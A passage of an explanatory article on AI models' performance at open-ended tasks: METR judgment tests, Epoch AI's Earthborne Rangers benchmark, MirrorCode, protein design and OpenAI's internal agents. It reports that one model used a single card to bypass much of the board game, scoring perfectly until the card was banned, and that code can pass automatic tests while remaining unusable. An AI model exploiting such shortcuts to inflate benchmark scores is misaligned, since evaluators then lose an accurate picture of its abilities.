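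Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". There are still too few of them to draw a trend line for judgment like the one for software tasks.

### Learning a board game by playing it

Epoch AI, the institute behind the capabilities index, has tested planning with Earthborne Rangers, a board game in which a player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. Few people know the game, so models are unlikely to have memorised it, and because it uses mainly cards, poor vision does not hold them back. In the current set-up, described in Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a model plays the first five days of the game ten times, and its score is the better of its last two attempts. It has the rulebook, a card database and a folder for notes. The game defines success by 21 objectives, but the model has to discover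 for itself what they are.

At first the models did not improve with practice. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), published on 1 July, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 over 30 playthroughs of a board game. Their scores stayed roughly flat, far below an expert's 20 objectives.

Epoch AI traced much of this to a rule about fatigue. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. The deck therefore serves as the player's health, remaining time and supply of useful cards. A good player spends a little effort early in each round to neutralise threats.

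| Player | Cards lost to fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 0.6 | about 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | about 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | about 5.3 |

The models often pursued objectives recklessly and ran out of cards. They also explored too little. The player builds a deck before each playthrough, and the main choices allow 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 basic types. The models kept returning to a few types, even though they could use most of the playthroughs to experiment and the strongest deck might be able to score twice as much as the weakest. A guide written by an experienced player raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a more detailed guide later helped more.

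Those results held for about two months. Over the summer, Epoch AI recruited 15 people to play under conditions as close as possible to the models', and 13 finished. With the release of GPT-6 Astra, a model's average score rose above the median human's, and its best scores sometimes matched the top human's. Epoch AI reported in October that Astra had used one card to bypass much of the game, including managing fatigue, and had reached a perfect score on more than half of its attempts.

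Earlier models had played the same card without finding the trick, but the best human player had used it too. Epoch AI accepted the trick as a legitimate strategy but banned the card in September because it wanted to measure broad learning rather than the discovery of a single shortcut. Designers of open-ended tasks often have to decide whether to count a solution they did not foresee.

The models have also begun to learn from practice. Epoch AI measures this with a learning score, which is a model's result with ten playthroughs minus its result with two. In July these scores were zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three. Epoch AI dropped a longer version with 18 playthroughs because the additional practice made little difference.

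An outside audit in July found contradictions in the models' notes, which were filled with irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. The notes are a model's main way of carrying lessons from one playthrough to the next, so a model could write a readable account of every game and still learn nothing from it. Epoch AI has since seen more capable models take better notes.

Leading models also improved quickly at Slay the Spire, a computer card game that they could once barely win. Epoch AI found that within months they were winning more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest.

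### Rebuilding a program and inventing a protein

Designing software is more open-ended than playing a game with set rules. In MirrorCode, a test built by Epoch AI and METR, a model has to rebuild a real computer program from scratch, and some of these programs run to tens of thousands of lines. The model may work for weeks without help. It is given the program's required behaviour but has to design everything inside it, including how to divide the program into parts, what order to build them in and what to do when an early decision turns out badly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported on 8 July that the best model scored 56%. Developers have released several stronger models since then, so the best score may now be higher.

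A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and a designer may want one that sticks to a chosen target, such as part of a virus. There are 20 kinds of amino acid, so there are about 10¹³⁰ possible chains of 100. No one could list all these options, so a designer has to reason about which few are worth making.

The usefulness of an open-ended designer depends partly on how easily somebody else can reject its failures. Even a low success rate is valuable when a laboratory can make many designs and keep the ones that work. If 11% of a model's designs bind to their target, and every design has the same independent chance, 20 designs give a 90% chance of at least one success. METR could not use the model-designed evaluations this way, because a person has to read each one carefully to judge whether it is good.

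### Work that employees hand over

OpenAI's researchers use agents every day, which provides evidence about planning outside of tests. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which ideas to pursue.

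In November OpenAI published figures showing that the agents' performance varies widely by task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they complete 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs, where an agent watches a model in training for signs of trouble, but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, which means running finished models.

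This is far below a horizon of a working week. Ramez Naam, an author and investor, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that horizons in real work are far shorter than METR's method suggests. At 80% reliability, Naam puts them at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart for matching models gives estimates 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine and six hours. Naam also finds that the gap has been growing, since OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly than the extrapolations from June to October.

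The comparison has weaknesses, some of which Naam discusses. The estimates are converted to METR's scale using Epoch AI's capabilities index, which may not predict task length well. Some of the tasks employees set may be impossible, and no agent could reach 80% on a set with many of those. Employees may also delegate the tasks they find most awkward. Yet the figures suggest that task length is only part of the problem. If agents succeed nearly half the time on tasks of two to four hours but reach 80% only on tasks of about 15 minutes, they must also fail at many short tasks.

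Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the work of Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard expected of an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index. A general score can rank models well without measuring whether any of them is good enough for a particular job.

### Why models lag on open-ended work

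The most common explanation is that reinforcement learning rewards what a program can check, which suits mathematics and programming. Newsroom America cites choosing a new research direction as a task where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Consistent with this explanation, Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are harder to check.

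The board game complicates this account. A computer counts the objectives in Earthborne Rangers exactly, yet in July the models could not improve their count over 30 attempts. A score is therefore not enough by itself; a developer also has to train on that kind of problem. Epoch AI thought it plausible that focused training would help and that companies had not made it a priority. If that is right, the useful distinction is whether a problem resembles those in training, most of which happen to be checkable.

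Some of the gap may come from the measurements. Judges of open-ended work disagree, and they may reject a good design because it is unfamiliar, as the graders of research plans in *Idea2Plan* could. This would make models look worse than they are. But automatic scoring can make them look better. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when it judges their work as a whole instead of with automatic tests, since code can pass every test and still be too untidy to adopt. Better scoring will not close the gap when judging the work as a whole is the more realistic standard.

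Models also have little experience of long projects. METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. Training on such work is slow, because a 200-hour project gives one result in the time that one-hour exercises could give 200. Written text is a poor substitute because it usually leaves out the dead ends. Employees also know a lot that nobody has written down, such as which colleague's code is fragile, and METR compares its own tasks to the work of a new hire who lacks that knowledge.

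These explanations predict different results. Inexperience with long projects does not easily explain poor scores on philosophical arguments, because each judgment is brief. Unfair judges do not easily explain the flat scores in Earthborne Rangers. The lack of a quick check would not by itself explain why agents fail at three-quarters of complex inference coding tasks, since engineers can test much of that code by running it. All three causes probably contribute, in proportions that vary by task.

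### Whether the gap is closing

Naam's figures suggest that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. Newsroom America reports that computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised by METR's results on open-ended tasks, and that he welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations but said a fuller understanding needs much more work. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are known for treating AI as a normal technology, whose effects spread only as fast as people and organisations adapt to it.

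The argument for the opposite view is that models have improved quickly. In evaluation design, they went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above it" within a year. In July, practice in Earthborne Rangers did not help the best models, but by October it helped one of them complete five more objectives. Each time, critics could describe a weakness accurately and see it shrink within months. If a skill such as note-taking was the only obstacle, a modest improvement in that skill could suddenly make models much better at open-ended work.

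Both sides can be right about the same data, because models can improve at open-ended tasks while falling further behind their own performance on checkable ones. This would happen if, for example, they got ten times better each year at checkable tasks and three times better at open-ended ones. The growing gap matters when forecasting from METR's trend line to real projects, while the absolute level, which has been rising, matters when judging whether a model could soon plan a dangerous project. Neither side can yet give a reliable rate of improvement, because there are so few judgment tasks and the grades for them are rough.

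### How much each test depends on language

Language can play a part in a test when the model reads the task, when it works on it, and when somebody judges the result. Fluency is most likely to mislead during judging.

| Test | What the model has to work out | How language enters | What decides success |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks | The steps | Written instructions, then code | Mostly a program |
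| Evaluation design | What to measure and how | Throughout | METR's researchers |
| Scoring philosophical arguments | Which arguments are good | Throughout | Comparison with human performance |
| Earthborne Rangers | The objectives and a strategy | Rulebook, cards and notes | The game's own count |
| MirrorCode | The structure of the program | Mainly code | How well the program is rebuilt |
| Protein design | Which molecules to make | Knowledge of biology learned from text | A laboratory measurement |

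If polished writing had won models undeserved credit, it should have helped them most in evaluation design, where people judge a written proposal. METR's researchers accepted none of the models' proposals, but they are experts in the subject, and less expert readers might have accepted more. Writing quality doesn't directly affect results in Earthborne Rangers, MirrorCode or protein design. In protein design, for example, the result depends on whether the protein binds, however well the model explained its choice.

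In the language-heavy tests, the models could read the philosophical arguments and write an evaluation in good English, so a lack of language was not their main handicap there either. Knowledge gained from text also helps with open-ended work, since a model that had read no biology could hardly design a protein by reasoning.

Other tests give less verbal guidance. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without written instructions, so the player has to find out by acting what each move does and what counts as winning. Earthborne Rangers has a rulebook, so a model that did well there and badly on ARC-AGI-3 would be relying on written rules to form its plans. Animal-AI is a simulated three-dimensional arena where a program controls an agent that searches for food, in tasks adapted from experiments on animals. In both ARC-AGI-3 and Animal-AI, an AI system has to learn how things work without being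 told, as a crow has to learn what a stick is for.
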